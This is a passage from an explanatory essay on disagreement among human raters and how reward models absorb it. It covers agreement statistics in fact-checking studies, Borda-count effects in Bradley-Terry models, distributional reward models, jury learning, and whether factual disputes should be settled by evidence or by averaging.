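The remaining causes concerned refusals, such as disagreement over which way of declining a request was better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences rather than mistakes by raters. But errors in an answer contributed to about a quarter of the divided pairs in HelpSteer2, and some raters may have missed them, so not every divided label is legitimate.

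### Disagreement about facts and citations

Judges can agree closely when they read the same passage and answer a simple question about it. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two annotators agreed on citation support for 94 of 100 claims. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), two new annotators relabelled 50 claims using the passage behind the original verdict, and all three sets of labels matched for 94 per cent of the claims.

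Judges can agree on a verdict but disagree about the reason for it. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) reports that two annotators gave the same main label to 94 per cent of 250 scientific claims with candidate evidence. Both judged the evidence insufficient for 215 claims, but they agreed on the type of insufficiency for only 55 per cent of those. Such disagreement adds to the problem with rewarding a critique for matching one person's reasons.

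Finer labels also make agreement harder. For *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 human judgments of whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support. People chose the same label as GPT-4o 56 per cent of the time when they judged from scratch and 72 per cent when they saw its label first, perhaps because the label influenced them. Another person who rejudged 537 of the citations agreed with the original human judges only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.07) and somewhat more with GPT-4o (0.27).

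Some of these differences look like plain mistakes. One sentence described two of Taylor Swift's relationships, and a human judge marked it as fully supported by a passage whose quoted text covered only one. GPT-4o labelled the support partial, which seems right.

Judges who have to find their own evidence disagree more. In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had experts assess AI answers about the news. The experts' agreement, on a scale like kappa's, was 0.83 when classifying sources by type but only 0.39 when deciding whether claims were true. Their written reasons showed that they mostly differed over how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ about how much evidence "most" requires.

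Joseph and colleagues report a kappa of only 0.12 for their experts' overall verdicts, but this understates how much the experts agreed. All five experts agreed that three of the five claims had no relevant evidence. Kappa heavily discounts agreement on a very common label, and "no relevant evidence" made up 20 of the 25 verdicts.

Fact-checking organisations also disagree. *FACTors* (2025) cites an earlier comparison of two US organisations that had both checked 77 claims and reached the same verdict on 49. Even rare disagreements can affect a comparison between systems with similar scores. In the study where two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims, one annotator's labels gave both systems a support rate of 78 per cent, while the other's gave 78 and 86 per cent. With 50 claims per system, that eight-point gap amounts to four claims, and neither annotator's labels showed a statistically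 significant difference between the systems.

### What a single reward learns from divided labels

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the judge was and what they took "opened" to mean. The reward model must still give each answer one score, so it combines the judges' views in a way that nobody explicitly chose.

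Suppose three answers give the bridge's opening date:

- A gives 1912, the year of the first traffic, and cites a good source.
- B gives 1913, the year of the ceremony, and cites a good source.
- C gives 1913 without a source.

Sixty per cent of judges go by the first traffic and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 per cent go by the ceremony and rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often each answer wins.

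| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but the fitted reward model ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when judges compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their total win rates against the others, a rule known in voting theory as the *Borda count*. Fitted to the table with C's score set to 0, the model gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. It therefore predicts that B beats A 58 per cent of the time, although B loses 60 per cent of those comparisons.

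Without C, A would score 0.41 higher than B. Including C, an unsourced answer that almost nobody wants, changes which of the other two the model learns to give. If the judges disagree only about the meaning of "opened", B may be an acceptable compromise, since it has a source and no one ranks it last. But if the user had asked when traffic first crossed the bridge, B would be false and would still earn more reward than A.

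Judges can also exploit this rule. If the 60 per cent pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1.0 for C, and A would come first.

Comparisons also don't record how much each judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college adviser chatbot whose users are mostly well off and slightly prefer answers that don't mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose omitting the grant benefits 80 per cent of users by 1 point each and harms the other 20 per cent by 10 points each. Mentioning it is better by 1.2 points on average, but loses four comparisons out of five. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has.

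Reward models are also too decisive about pairs of answers that divide raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict scores from 1 to 5, using labels averaged across raters. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed and 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers. GPT-style judge models have a similar fault. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 73 per cent of the pairs on which people agreed and 76 per cent of those on which they disagreed most.

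### Predicting the spread of judgments

One alternative is to keep every rater's label and train on the share who chose each answer. But *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary reward model can express disagreement only by narrowing the gap between scores. It therefore scores an even split the same way whether every judge is indifferent or half strongly prefer one answer and half the other.

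A *distributional reward model* predicts a range of scores for each answer instead. In a common version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap into a probability using a bell curve. The table shows how Zhang and colleagues' versions compared with an ordinary reward model. Detection is the chance of rating a divided pair as more divisive than an agreed one, so guessing would score 0.5.

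| Reward model | MultiPref: preferred answer chosen (%) | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: preferred answer chosen (%) | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 66.3 | 0.46 | 68.3 | 0.48 |
| Mean and spread | 66.4 | 0.62 | 68.4 | 0.58 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9 | 0.65 |

Predicting the spread reduced accuracy little or not at all, but detection remained far from reliable. Siththaranjan and colleagues found a clearer signal when they mixed helpfulness and harmlessness labels without telling the model which was which. The answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone, but only 53 per cent for the mixture.

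The researchers then gave each answer a score near the bottom of its predicted range, to penalise answers that some judges would reject. On prompts designed to extract harmful content, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time. The best cautious version did so 13 per cent of the time, but was two points less accurate on helpfulness. The same caution could rank a true answer on a contested subject below a vague one that nobody dislikes.

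The spread is also hard to measure. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves the formula's predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how large the disagreement is. Fang and colleagues prove that two extra labels per answer solve this, one for whether the answer clears a low bar of quality and one for whether it clears a high bar. Suppose the bars are at 0 and 2. If 84 per cent of judges put an answer above the low bar and 16 per cent put it above the high one, its mean is 1 and its spread is 1. If the figures are 69 and 31 per cent, the mean is still 1 but the spread is 2. Their method beat the alternatives on four datasets, but reward models and judge models supplied the extra labels, so the predicted spread may not match disagreement among people.

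A bell curve can also misrepresent judges' ratings. If half the judges rate an answer 1 and half rate it 5, a curve centred on 3 peaks at a rating nobody gave. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that human ratings often cluster or polarise this way. Its model can predict a distribution with several peaks, and does so more often when people disagree more.

### Modelling individual judges and choosing a jury

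Predicting the spread of labels doesn't show which annotators disagree. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), a competition on learning from disagreement, therefore had one task for predicting the spread and another for predicting each annotator's label. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a language model examples of annotators' past labels. The model predicted their new labels effectively, and combining these predictions gave a competitive estimate of the spread.

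*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam et al., 2022) uses such predictions to let a developer choose whose judgment counts.

1. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a comment's toxicity.
2. The developer fills 12 jury seats by characteristics such as gender, race or politics.
3. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts their votes and takes the median result.

The model's predictions of individual annotators' ratings were off by an average of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so people's views differed a great deal within groups. When 16 online moderators designed their own juries, about 14 per cent of the decisions changed, mainly on comments that had divided annotators.

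Gordon and colleagues discuss several drawbacks. Whoever picks the jury can exclude people, by accident or on purpose. The system needs private information about annotators and may misrepresent small groups. A company could also blame the jury for its own policy. Chat logs rarely contain the necessary personal details, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that annotators' identities are often missing from preference data too.

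The tests covered only toxicity, where targets of abuse have a special claim to be heard. Whether a passage supports a date doesn't depend on the reader's gender, so a jury for citations should represent relevant expertise. Wilde and colleagues do something similar by letting senior experts settle disputed labels. This produces one usable label, but it trains the model to the senior experts' standard. A jury also returns a single verdict, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed to respect diversity can reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

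### Stating the dispute

An answer can explain the disagreement instead of choosing a side. "The first traffic crossed in December 1912, and the official ceremony followed in 1913" should satisfy both historians. Joseph and colleagues found that experts who chose different labels often gave similar explanations and accepted each other's as valid. They propose that fact-checking systems ask users what they mean and present several expert views, but they did not build one.

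Some fact-checking organisations already publish a sentence or more instead of a label such as "half-true", according to *Show Me the Work* (2025). This lets them specify which parts of a claim are true, but one fact-checker warned that word choice can manipulate readers emotionally.

Current judge models would encourage only part of this behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that, for ambiguous requests, a judge model gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings, but 6.9 to answers that asked for clarification. A reward for covering several views could also teach a model to invent disputes. If one history book misprints a date as 1921, an answer that presents 1921 as a rival view misleads the reader. Each view would need to be checked separately for support, and the answer would have to distinguish a real dispute from a known mistake.

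### Should a factual dispute be averaged?

The case against averaging judgments on factual questions has four premises.

1. Once people agree on what a factual question means, its answer doesn't depend on how many judges accept it.
2. A reward fitted to judges' choices depends on how many of them prefer each answer.
3. Judges can share an error, so the answer with the most support can be false.
4. Training on such a reward then makes the model more likely to state the falsehood.

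Developers should therefore settle factual disputes with evidence and reserve averaging for other kinds of disagreement. *Position* (2026) makes a related argument that models must first meet an objective minimum standard and, above it, should accommodate different preferences only in legitimate trade-offs between values.

Many independent judgments are often good evidence about facts, which justifies using votes to estimate the answer when checking is too expensive. It doesn't justify keeping the vote as the target after someone has found better evidence.

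A more serious reply is that judges often can't tell a factual dispute from a dispute about standards. In the Security Council example, one expert marks the claim true and another marks it false, as they would if one had misread a source. Wilde and colleagues could identify the cause only because the experts had written down their reasons. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that people sometimes disagree about which facts matter, so more facts won't settle the question. A developer who calls such a dispute factual may be imposing a standard of proof without realising it.

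Cases where competent judges disagree may make up a larger share of disputes as automatic fact-checkers improve. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that the fact-checkers' remaining conflicts with human labels then come mainly from label errors and ambiguous claims. In *NewsBench*, senior fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that experts had accepted and an AI judge had rejected. In 60 per cent of cases, the AI judge was right or the claim was meaningfully ambiguous. One claim was that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained. A strict reader would call that false, while a lenient one might accept it as roughly right.

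The reply doesn't refute any of the four premises, but it shows that a developer can't apply the conclusion using labels alone. Judges would also have to record what they took the claim to mean, which passage they relied on and how much proof they required. If two judges agree on all three and still choose different labels, one of them has probably made a mistake, which rereading the passage closely should reveal. The two historians would write down different meanings of "opened", so the developer could train the model to give both dates.
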